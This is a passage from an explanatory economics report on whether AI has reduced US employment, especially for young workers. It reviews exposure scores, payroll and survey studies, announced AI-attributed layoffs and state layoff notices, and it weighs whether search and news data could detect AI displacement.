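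Unemployment claims can stay low even if AI has reduced the number of jobs. Brown quotes a company in a November survey of service firms: "Business is growing, but we're utilizing AI to cover the workload." That firm apparently used AI for the extra work instead of hiring, which doesn't add to claims.

### How researchers score AI exposure

No official series counts the jobs that AI has replaced, so most studies compare occupations with high and low AI exposure. The most common exposure scores come from Eloundou and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-4 judge in 2023 whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. As Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi explain in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could achieve this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software or image recognition, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score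 is a weighted average of its task scores.

Suppose tasks scoring 1 take up 30% of a job's time, tasks scoring 0.5 take up 40%, and tasks scoring 0 take up the rest. The job's exposure is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50. No data can settle the choice of a half weight. With a weight of 0 the same job scores 0.30, and with a weight of 1, 0.70. Mouchel and colleagues rescored 18,796 tasks with seven newer models. Using their main index, they counted fewer exposed workers than under the 2023 scores when tasks that need extra software got half weight, but more when those tasks got no weight.

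Other scores measure what people already use AI for. Anthropic's index, for example, counts the tasks that users bring to its chatbot, Claude. Brookings, a US think tank, points out that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on use. Studies can therefore reach different results partly because they class different occupations as exposed. A high score also doesn't mean that AI is replacing anyone, since an employer may want more of a task done if a tool halves the time it takes.

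### The employment gap among young workers

The best-known evidence of AI displacement comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and compare employment across these groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

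| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations has fallen to 89% of its starting level. If it had kept pace with the rest, it would have reached 110%, so it is 19% lower than it would have been (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job losses across the economy.

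The gap comes mainly from hiring rates, which diverged between highly exposed occupations and the least exposed ones. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger reach a similar result by using résumés and job postings to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. They find that junior employment falls sharply at adopting firms relative to the others, while senior employment barely changes, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Comparing firms avoids some of the problems of comparing occupations, which differ in many ways besides AI. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do might have cut junior hiring anyway.

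Differences between types of AI use also give some support to an AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered several measures of Claude use together, only automated use, where people hand over the whole task, was associated with lower employment among young workers. Employment growth in that age group was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automated use.

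### Interest rates, education and past downturns

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that rising interest rates explain the fall in job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI. They find that postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet say these industries are especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

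A general hiring freeze can look like a cut aimed at entry-level jobs. If an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, and for a year it hires nobody and lays nobody off, the group aged 22–25 shrinks from 400 to 300, or by 25%. Its 25-year-olds turn 26, and no new 22-year-olds join. The next age group stays the same size because those 26-year-olds replace the workers who age out of it. The decline in the youngest group produces no unemployment claims.

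Interest rates explain the start of the decline better than its continuation. The gap widened from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026, well after rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested how much of the gap other features of an occupation could explain. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22–25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with data back to 2018.

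| The comparison allows for | Difference in growth, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the difference, though this result depends on how well the measure captures an occupation's sensitivity to them. Controlling for education halves the difference, and with all three controls the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, which includes zero. The effect of the education control is hard to interpret, because demand for the work graduates do may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be reducing demand for graduates because it can do that work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their results descriptive patterns, not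 estimates of AI's effect, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.

Government data show a similar gap, but it is not new. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) use the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which cover private employment by industry and state. They measure how far employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries fell behind their employment elsewhere, then subtract the same figure for workers aged 35–44. The shortfall was about 16% by late 2025, compared with about 15% after the 2001 recession and about 18% after the 2008–2009 recession. Generative AI cannot have caused the two earlier shortfalls.

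Employment in exposed industries fell for older workers too in the earlier episodes, but rose slightly for them in the recent one. The recent estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

Meng and Chen's household data fit an AI explanation somewhat better. In the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the unemployment rate, the shortfall for workers aged 22–25 was about 2% from November 2022 to June 2025 and 12% from July 2025 to September 2026. A shortfall caused by higher interest rates in 2022 should have appeared earlier. But the 12% estimate is fragile, since it falls to 2% when every combination of occupation, state and month gets equal weight. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations also hardly changed in absolute terms, while their employment in other occupations grew by about 8%.

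Taken together, the data make it fairly likely that exposed occupations have become harder for young people to enter. AI has plausibly contributed, particularly since 2024, but nobody has shown how much.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Studies of all workers mostly find no effect. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, finds that the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 for the least exposed fifth. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, finds little relation between exposure and total employment, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab. A follow-up that allowed for underlying differences between occupations reached the same conclusion.

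These results conflict less with the payroll data than they seem to. Workers aged 22–25 hold only 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford lab's payroll sample, so even a large gap among them barely affects the total. Unemployment rates by occupation can also miss reduced hiring, because statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, and a graduate who has never worked doesn't have one.

Evidence from Denmark challenges the AI explanation more strongly. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers there, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. If AI were the main cause, the decline should have been larger where people used it more. AI could still be the cause if firms are holding back hiring because they expect it to improve, whether or not they have encouraged its use yet. The data neither rule this out nor support it.

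### How much displacement the null results leave possible

A study that finds no effect may be too imprecise to detect one. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) calculates how much job loss such studies could have missed.

Meng and Chen start from surveys in which employed Americans report how much they use generative AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, workers used it for 4.1% to 6.3% of their work hours and saved 1.4% to 2.2% of their work hours, so each hour of use saved about 0.36 hours. Meng and Chen then consider an extreme case in which employers cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved. An occupation whose workers used AI for 10% of their hours would lose about 3.6% of its employment.

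Next they re-estimate the Budget Lab's comparison of exposed and less exposed occupations. Employment grew about 1% more in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, with a 95% interval from about 5% less to about 8% more. They then convert the lower end of that interval into the same units as the extreme case, based on how much each group uses AI.

| Comparison | Largest job loss the data allow, per unit of AI time | Loss if all saved time became lost jobs |
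|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Chandar, a similar study | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Neither comparison can rule out the extreme case, in which employers have turned all of the reported time savings into job cuts, because the data in both are consistent with an even larger loss.

The best estimate in both comparisons is still a slight gain in employment, so this does not make such cuts likely. The Budget Lab margin is also narrow, at 0.37 against 0.36 in one version that removes earlier trends. The calculation assumes that AI hours rise in proportion to exposure, and Meng and Chen made several choices after seeing their results. Still, it shows that "no detectable effect" is compatible with anything from a small gain to a substantial loss. The Danish data are more informative. By Meng and Chen's conversion, they are compatible with at most about a third of the saved time having become lost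 jobs for young workers, if people who took up AI because they were encouraged to saved as much time as the average user.

### Why missing jobs produce few claims

If AI mainly reduces hiring, unemployment claims are the wrong data for detecting its effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) matched people in the Current Population Survey to measures of AI exposure and adoption. Since large language models arrived, the rate at which unemployed people find work has fallen more for those from high-exposure, high-adoption jobs than for others. The rate at which people lose those jobs has hardly changed relative to other jobs.

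Ahn and Carollo estimate that AI has raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate when the economy is neither booming nor in recession, by about 0.2 percentage points. They stress that this is very uncertain. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, it would mean about 340,000 more people out of work at any time. Initial claims need not rise, because these people take longer to find new jobs but lose them no more often than before, as in early 2008. Continued claims, which count people still drawing benefits, would include some of them, but not those who never qualified or whose benefits had run out.

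The split between hiring and job loss is less certain than these studies suggest, because it depends on how researchers count very short jobs. Meng and Chen's study of young workers divides the relative decline in employment in two ways. The contributions below are in log points, which are close to percentages.

| Jobs counted | From hiring | From people leaving jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hires and departures | −4.6 | −19.1 | −23.7 |
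| Only hires still employed at the end of the quarter, and departures from jobs held at its start | −14.8 | −8.9 | −23.7 |

A person who starts a job in April and leaves in May counts as both a hire and a departure in the first row, but as neither in the second. These short jobs probably lead to few claims, because a graduate who loses a first job after a few weeks usually hasn't earned enough to qualify. Departures from longer jobs could produce more claims, but the data don't separate layoffs from resignations.

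Some AI displacement takes the form of layoffs, which unemployment claims could record. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Hyman and colleagues that finds suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed graduates in California. Employers also increasingly give AI as a reason for job cuts. PYMNTS's *AI Effect Showing Up in US Employment Numbers* (2026) reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted nearly 102,000 announced job cuts attributed to AI by about the start of July 2026.

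Those announcements are weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs. Brookings points out that a chief executive would rather credit AI for a layoff than admit hiring too many people after the pandemic. SIEPR reports that human resources executives see AI's effect more in combined roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

The share of lost jobs that leads to claims could be very small. Suppose AI eliminated a million jobs in a year, 700,000 because employers never advertised the openings and 300,000 through layoffs. In 2022, 37% of job losers applied for benefits. At that rate, the layoffs would produce 111,000 claims, or about 2,100 a week.

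### How large the effect would have to be

PRISM's typical error in 2017–2019 was about 13,900 claims a week. If AI caused 5,000 extra claims every week, or 260,000 a year, the increase would be well within that error. Even if the model's predictions included none of these extra claims, its typical error would rise only to √(13,900² + 5,000²), or about 14,800.

The evidence on AI and employment gives a rough idea of realistic weekly numbers. The last two rows of the table are based on a total of about 160 million US jobs, with the missing jobs spread evenly from November 2022 to June 2026.

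| Case | Jobs | Jobs per week |
|---|---|---|
| Announced cuts that employers attributed to AI in early 2026 | 102,000 | about 4,000 |
| Whole employment gap for ages 22–25 in the ADP data, scaled to the country | 1.4 million | 7,600 |
| All reported time savings become lost jobs | 3.5 million | 19,000 |

For the second row, about 57% of young workers in the ADP data were in the two most exposed fifths, and young workers held 7.4% of jobs. A 21-percentage-point difference in growth for that group amounts to 0.9% of all employment. This estimate is probably too high for the country as a whole, because the ADP firms have more exposed jobs than average and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The estimate also attributes the entire gap to AI.

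Only the extreme case would exceed PRISM's weekly error, and only if every lost job led to a claim. If 37% of lost jobs led to claims, 19,000 lost jobs a week would produce about 7,000 claims. AI could therefore have eliminated several million jobs by mid-2026 without making any single week's claims look unusual.

Averaging over many weeks makes a lasting shift easier to detect, because random errors partly cancel while the shift remains. If weekly errors are independent, an average over n weeks has an error of 13,900/√n. The table shows how long a forecaster would need for an 80% chance of detecting the shift, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The last column assumes that errors in neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.5, which roughly triples the time.

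| Extra claims a week | Extra claims a year | Weeks needed, independent errors | Weeks needed, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 104,000 | 299 | about 900 |
| 5,000 | 260,000 | 48 | about 140 |
| 10,000 | 520,000 | 12 | about 36 |
| 20,000 | 1,040,000 | 3 | about 9 |

In principle, a shift of 5,000 claims a week is detectable after about one to three years if the model misses all of the extra claims every week, as the table assumes. PRISM would miss fewer because it uses past claims to make its predictions. If past claims have a total weight of 0.8, the model picks up 4,000 of the 5,000 within weeks and misses only 1,000. Detecting an average miss of 1,000 would take about 1,200 weeks, or 23 years, even with independent errors. Refitting the model's constant each week would shrink the miss further.

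If people who lose their jobs to AI look up benefits as other claimants do, the search index rises along with claims and the nowcast stays accurate, so an accurate nowcast is not evidence that AI displacement is absent. Nowcast errors are informative only when the relation between searching and claiming has changed.

A forecaster could stop refitting the model and track how far claims drift from its predictions. That gap would include any lasting effect of AI, but also every other lasting change since the model was last fitted. The four-week average of claims fell by about 57,000 between June 2023 and November 2026, more than 11 times the size of a 5,000-claim effect. If AI had been adding 5,000 claims a week by the end of that period, the average would have been 189,000 without it, rather than 194,000. Detecting that difference would require knowing how hiring, interest rates and benefit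 rules would have changed claims without AI.

Breaking claims down by occupation would help more than averaging over a longer period. If occupations exposed to AI normally produced 20,000 claims a week, an extra 5,000 would raise their total by 25% but a national total of 200,000 by only 2.5%. A rise confined to exposed occupations would also be harder to attribute to fraud or a general downturn. It could still reflect interest rates or earlier over-hiring, and the data would omit people whom employers never hired.

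## Attempts to read AI's effect on jobs from searches and online attention

Some researchers have compared online interest in AI directly with the job market, without using unemployment claims. Some people are interested in AI because they have lost work to it or fear they will, while others are curious about a new product or want a job in the field. An index of this interest tracks AI displacement only if people who have lost work, or can't find any, cause most of its movements.

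### Searches for AI jobs

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, counts searches on the site for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "GenAI". These searches grew 11-fold between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and early 2026, while the total number of searches was roughly the same at both dates. AI-related searches still made up less than 1% of the total in early 2026, so their share in November 2022 must have been below about 0.1%.

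People who search for "AI" on a job site are mostly looking for work that involves AI, though some are just curious. A few may have lost their last job to AI, but the count doesn't separate them from programmers in secure jobs who want better pay. Employers' demand for AI skills also exceeded this interest. Nearly 5% of job postings mentioned AI or a related skill at the end of February 2026. That figure uses a longer list of keywords than the search count, but Indeed found far fewer searches than postings even when it used the same list for both.

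The searches followed model releases only loosely. They roughly tripled in the months after ChatGPT appeared, then stayed level for much of 2023 and the first half of 2024, although Google, Meta and Anthropic kept releasing models. They surged again in mid-2024, after Claude 3, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, and in early 2025, after Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1. Companies release major models so often that almost any rise will follow one within a few months, and the 2025 surge also coincided with the usual January increase in job hunting. Indeed warns against assuming that a release caused a change.

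### Tracing the weeks after a surge in searches

Yilmazkuday (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and labor markets*, applies a method called local projections to weekly Google Trends data. Local projections estimate how one series typically behaves in the weeks after another one changes. The researcher fits a separate regression for each number of weeks ahead, h:

y(t+h) = a(h) + b(h) × x(t) + controls + error

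Here x could be a search index for AI and y a measure of the labour market. The controls are usually past values of both, so b(h) reflects the part of x that its own past does not explain. Plotting b(0), b(1), b(2), ... shows the response of y week by week. Each horizon has its own regression, so a mistake in the model for next week doesn't carry over into the estimate for ten weeks ahead.

The meaning of the response depends on the choice of y. Suppose y is the search index for "unemployment", and a large company announces layoffs and blames AI. Searches for AI rise by 20 points that week. Searches for "unemployment" rise by 10 points that week, are still up 4 points the next, and then return to normal. If most surges look like this, b(0) is 0.5, b(1) is 0.2 and b(2) is zero. The chart would seem to show AI hurting the labour market for two weeks, when people were only reacting to the news,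 possibly before anyone at the company had left.

Using official job counts as y would remove that problem, but AI displacement is probably slow, so it would still be hard to measure. With 150 weeks of data, a regression for 26 weeks ahead has 124 observations, but they overlap so heavily that they cover fewer than six separate half-years. A rise in interest rates during one of those half-years could account for the whole response. Local projections on weekly data are therefore best suited to measuring quick reactions to AI news, the quickest of which are worry and curiosity.

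### Online discussion and later job-market changes

Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claim. In *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, they report that discussion of large language models on Reddit and in the news predicts changes in the job market one to seven months ahead.

Their discussion data come from REALM, a collection of Reddit posts and news articles about how people use these models, labelled by the users' occupation. For each of 13 occupational groups, they compare the monthly volume of discussion with four outcomes. One is Indeed's index of job postings. The other three come from about 4 million LinkedIn profiles: net hiring (people starting jobs minus people leaving, as a share of those employed), how long people stay in a job, and the gap between jobs. The formal tests cover the 25 months from June 2022 to June 2024.

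They use Granger causality tests to check whether past discussion helps predict an outcome once the outcome's own past values are in the regression. Despite the name, a positive result doesn't establish cause. They also forecast one and three months ahead, refitting the model each time on the latest ten months. If they ran every combination, they ran many tests.

| Type of test | Combinations | Number | False positives expected at the 5% level | At the 1% level |
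|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granger causality | 13 occupations × 4 outcomes × 2 sources × 7 lags | 728 | 36 | 7 |
| Forecasts | 13 occupations × 4 outcomes × 2 sources × 2 horizons | 208 | 10 | 2 |

Cao and colleagues describe no correction for the number of tests. Chance is still unlikely to explain all their results, because they name eight combinations for job postings that are significant at the 1% level, and 182 tests would produce about two by chance. But the expected numbers in the table assume that each test is valid, which is doubtful with such short series.

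A test with seven lags estimates 15 coefficients from at most 25 months of data. The forecasting exercise produces at most 15 one-month-ahead forecasts for each series. Its benchmark is an autoregressive model fitted to ten observations, which is too few to make it hard to beat.

The series also trend over time. Discussion of language models rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, while job postings fell in every occupation from mid-2022, most steeply in computing. Cao and colleagues link the turn in postings to higher interest rates and a correction in technology hiring. They start their analysis in June 2022 to avoid that turn, but postings kept falling afterwards. When one series rises for two years and another falls, past values of the first will often seem to help predict the second, whatever the reason for the fall.

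Two of the LinkedIn measures probably contain a trend that comes from how they are calculated. To allow for people whose next job hasn't started yet, Cao and colleagues divide each gap between jobs by the time from the end of the first job to the date they collected the data. If they collected it in June 2025, a six-month gap after a job that ended in June 2022 would count as 6/36, or 0.17, while the same gap after a job that ended in June 2024 would count as 6/12, or 0.50. The measure would triple even though people took just as long to find work. Long gaps that haven't ended are missing from the later months, which offsets part of this rise. The measure of job tenure uses the same kind of division.

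Some of the detailed results are also hard to reconcile with displacement. Postings reacted to discussion fastest in healthcare, within a month, but took five months in computing, where Cao and colleagues find that adoption of generative AI was concentrated. They give the lag for postings in education as about seven months in one place and one month in another. The published results consist of p-values and gains in accuracy, which don't show whether hiring rose or fell after discussion increased.

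REALM collects examples of people using language models, so it mostly captures use and curiosity. The study could capture job loss only through its outcome measures, and one of these, the LinkedIn gap, leaves out anyone who has not found another job. The clearest visual pattern in the study is a rise in moves into AI-related jobs during and after surges in discussion, which concerns opportunity rather than job loss.

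### News attention and the unemployment rate

In *Do AI Expectations Reduce Unemployment in the United States?*, Akyildirim, Bekci and Gozgor (2026) built an index of attention to AI from news coverage in the LexisNexis database and added it to a Phillips curve, an equation that relates unemployment to inflation. In monthly data from January 2000 to December 2025, more attention to AI went with lower unemployment. The relation was U-shaped, so each further rise in attention went with a smaller fall in unemployment. It also weakened after COVID-19 began.

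Unemployment moves in long waves, and the 312-month sample contains only a few of them. Unemployment was high for years after the 2008–2009 recession, when newspapers wrote little about AI, and low in the late 2010s and again from 2022, when they wrote a great deal about it. This timing could produce much of the correlation even if AI had no effect on jobs.

The weakening after COVID-19 matters more for tracking AI displacement. The relation is weakest in the 70 months from March 2020, which include the whole period since ChatGPT's release, the only years when generative AI could have replaced many workers. A forecaster who fitted the equation to data up to 2019 would have relied on a coefficient that was about to shrink, the kind of regime change that undermines search-based nowcasts.

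Akyildirim and colleagues interpret their index as a measure of expectations about AI. On that reading, it mostly reflects optimism, since firms that expect AI to raise productivity may invest and hire. *The macroeconomic effects of AI uncertainty* (2026) uses a different selection of newspaper articles, those expressing uncertainty about AI, and reports that sharp rises in its index are followed by lower share prices, hours worked and wages. Reyes (2026) explains that both results are possible because the same AI news can raise hopes for productivity and create doubt about jobs, wages and regulation. An index that counts all mentions of AI combines the two, so the sign of its estimated effect will depend on which was stronger in the period studied.

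### Nothing reliable to train on

No official series counts the jobs lost to AI, so none of these attempts can fit a model to measured losses or check its errors against them. A forecaster can plot searches for "replaced by AI", but can't tell whether a ten-point rise in the search index reflects 10,000 lost jobs or one widely read article.

Fitting the model to a substitute target works only if the errors in the substitute have nothing to do with searching. For a single predictor,

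fitted coefficient = true coefficient + covariance of the target's error with searches / variance of searches

Random errors in the target have no covariance with searches, so they make the estimate less precise without biasing it. Publicity can bias it. Suppose AI displacement is unrelated to searches for "AI layoffs", but employers attribute 200 more job cuts to AI for every point on that index, because the subject is in the news and investors like that explanation. The fitted coefficient is then 200, entirely because of publicity. The model might also look successful because it forecasts employers' announcements very well.

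A more promising approach uses searches only to measure awareness of AI and counts jobs separately. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study that grouped the job posts on a freelancing platform into categories such as writing, software and graphic design. The number of posts fell more in categories where Google searches showed more awareness of what ChatGPT could do. Because the study counted actual job posts, worry about AI alone can't explain the result. The searches might still have followed the decline, if freelancers looked up ChatGPT after clients stopped hiring them. Freelance work is also a small part of the labour market and, as with claims, nobody publishes an equivalent count of posts for all jobs.

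### Employers' stated reasons for layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas produces the closest thing to a national count by adding up announced job cuts and recording the reasons employers give. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that employers had cited AI for 142,393 cuts in 2026 by the end of November, or 21% of the total. A year earlier the figure was 54,694. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives the total to July. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives the totals for November and for the period since Challenger began counting AI separately in 2023. The differences between these totals show that the count grows unevenly.

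| Period | Announced cuts attributed to AI | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 16,989 | under 1,000 |
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 4,972 |
| December 2025 | 142 | 142 |
| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | 16,102 |
| August to October 2026 | 8,688 | 2,896 |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 20,992 |

Later revisions could partly explain why the December 2025 figure is so small. Even so, AI can't have replaced 16 times as many workers in November 2026 as in October. The count jumps because a few large companies make announcements in some months and not others.

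One company probably accounts for most of the November jump. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in the *Challenger Report* that consumer-products firms announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012, and that Ohio led all states with 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble, an Ohio consumer-products company, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Spread over four years, 15,000 cuts come to about 72 a week, and some will happen through retirement. A search model trained on Challenger's figures would match searches from November 2026 to job losses that will mostly happen years later.

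Part of the rise in AI's share of announced job cuts comes from a fall in the total. Employers announced 692,510 cuts for all reasons in the first 11 months of 2026, down 41% from 1,170,821 a year earlier. If the total had not fallen, the same number of cuts attributed to AI would have raised its share from about 5% to 12%, rather than to 21%.

The count is also based on what employers say and does not independently measure what caused each cut, as *Human Resources Director* points out. The publication quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, who sees no sign in the labour data that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. The count may be too high because executives have an incentive to credit AI, or too low because some firms may avoid mentioning AI for fear of a backlash.

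Challenger's AI count is better used as a list of dates and companies for closer study than as a training target. It has fewer than 50 monthly observations, more than 90% of its total comes from the last two years, and its errors vary with publicity.

### Layoff notices

WARN laws usually require employers planning a mass layoff to notify the state in advance. The notices name the company, place and date, so they are far more useful for a local test than a national total is. California requires 60 days' notice, so a search index would have to improve on a public document that appears two months before the layoffs.

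Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing layoff notices whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. The National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none blamed AI or automation.

This contrasts with employers' public announcements. About 5% of the cuts that Challenger counted in the first 11 months of 2025 cited AI. If each of 160 companies had ticked the box with that probability, seven or eight would have ticked it on average, and the chance of none doing so would have been about one in 2,000. But the 5% is a share of workers, so a few very large companies could account for it. If only 1% of companies had cut jobs because of AI, there would be a one-in-five chance of finding none among 160. The notices therefore suggest that few employers in New York will attribute layoffs to AI on an official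 form, but they don't show how many could have.

More states now want this information. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law requiring employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The law leaves the size thresholds unchanged, so small layoffs will still go unreported. Giella counts three states that require some such disclosure.

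New York's legislature has also passed a bill that would cover hiring as well as layoffs. Businesses with more than 50 employees would report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August 2026 the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Annual reports are too infrequent for fitting a weekly model, but they could show whether places where the search index rose most also had the most employers reporting reduced hiring.

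### A test that could separate job loss from worry

A credible test has to be able to fail, so the researcher would first publish a list of search terms, the expected sign for each and the test's start date. This prevents the researcher from choosing terms that happened to fit, and it keeps the number of tests small. With four main tests, a result needs a p-value below 1.25% to keep the overall risk of a false positive under 5%. With 728 tests, the threshold would be 0.007%.

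The search terms should form separate indices, with searches about filing for unemployment benefits kept apart from those driven by news. Searches for jobs in exposed occupations, such as "copywriter jobs", need their own index to cover people who were never hired. Searches for jobs in AI, such as those on Indeed, need another. The explanations for a surge in AI-related searching then predict different patterns across the indices.

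| Explanation | Filing searches | Job searches in exposed occupations | News searches about AI and jobs | Payroll employment in exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs caused by AI | Up | Up | Up or unchanged | Down |
| Reduced hiring because of AI | Little change | Up | Up or unchanged | Down |
| Worry | Little change | Perhaps up | Up | Unchanged |
| Curiosity or opportunity | Unchanged | Unchanged, but searches for AI jobs up | Perhaps up | Unchanged or up |

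If anxious employees also start looking for other jobs, searches alone can't distinguish reduced hiring from worry. The payroll column can, but payroll data arrive later. An ordinary recession would also produce the pattern in the first row, so the test needs comparisons in which a recession or higher interest rates should affect both sides.

Placebo occupations are one such comparison. If searches for roofing jobs "predict" AI displacement as well as searches for copywriting jobs do, the model is tracking the general state of the economy. To choose the exposed and placebo occupations, a researcher should use ones that several AI-exposure scores agree on. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* compared exposure scores with monthly records from state unemployment-insurance offices and found that single scores predicted an occupation's unemployment risk poorly, while a combination of scores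 did much better.

Placebo periods from before generative AI are just as important, because the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) describes a pattern that generative AI can't have started. Meng and Chen include one in their study of null results. Across 686 occupations, they estimated the link between AI exposure and employment growth at −0.007 for May 2022 to May 2025 (95% interval −0.022 to 0.008) and 0.010 for the placebo period, May 2016 to May 2019 (interval −0.014 to 0.034). The placebo estimate was further from zero, so a coefficient as small as the later one is not evidence of displacement.

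The state records in the exposure study cover unemployment by occupation, state and month from 2010 to 2020, so they would suit a longer placebo test. Because generative AI had no effect on unemployment in those years, running the complete search model on them would show how often it gives a false alarm.

The third comparison uses places or firms that adopt AI at different times, in the way that Larson and Sinclair used the different dates on which states declared an emergency in 2020. For area s in week t, the regression could be

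log(filing index) = constant for area s + constant for week t + β × [1 if a large employer in area s has adopted AI by week t, otherwise 0] + error

The constant for each week removes anything that affects every area equally, including national news about AI. The constant for each area removes lasting differences between places, such as a habit of searching more. If β is 0.10, filing searches are about 10% higher after adoption than they would otherwise have been. The effect should appear only after adoption, which a researcher can check by looking at the preceding months.

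Lasting differences between places seriously weaken simple comparisons between them. *Awareness of artificial intelligence* finds more awareness of AI and ChatGPT in more prosperous US states, so a comparison of states could mistake the effect of prosperity for an effect of AI. In California, the Chicago Fed found that the link between searches and claims was four to five times stronger over time within metropolitan areas than between them. Both findings favour comparing each area with its own past.

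AI adoption is harder to date than an emergency declaration, and a company in trouble may adopt AI and lay people off for the same reason. Layoff notices would help with dating, and areas where similar companies have not yet adopted AI would serve as a comparison.

Local search data could detect a sudden layoff but not a gradual one. Suppose one employer dismisses 500 people in an area with 1,000 claims a week. If 37% of them file for benefits, the share of job losers who did so in 2022, and all file in the same week, claims rise by 185, or 18.5%. If filing searches respond with the elasticity of about 1 that economists found after hurricanes, they rise by a similar percentage. That rise would be detectable for a term with 200 matching searches in Google's sample, where the sampling error is about 7%, but not for a term with 20, where it is about 22%. Averaging ten independent downloads would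 reduce the larger error to about 7%. If the employer instead spread the 500 dismissals over a year, they would add fewer than four claims a week, or less than 0.4%, and no amount of averaging would distinguish this increase from ordinary local changes.

The final test of search data should be how well it forecasts payroll and survey figures. Each month, the researcher would publish a forecast of young workers' employment in exposed and placebo occupations before the figures came out. In the ADP payroll data, the employment gap for young workers widened by a little under 0.4 percentage points a month between July 2025 and June 2026. Anyone could have forecast much of that by assuming that the gap would keep growing at its recent pace. Search data would have to improve on that forecast, by more in exposed occupations than in placebo ones, and still do so after the model includes job postings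 and the index of news-driven searches.

One national series gives only 12 forecasts a year, so it could take several years to tell whether the index improves them. Forecasting many occupations and areas at once would add evidence sooner, though less than the number of series implies, because a recession would hit most of them together. The Current Population Survey should be a second check, since ADP covers only its own clients. If the index improved forecasts of the payroll data but not of the survey, the reason might be the kind of firms that use ADP, and a researcher would have to settle whether it was before calling the index a measure of AI displacement.
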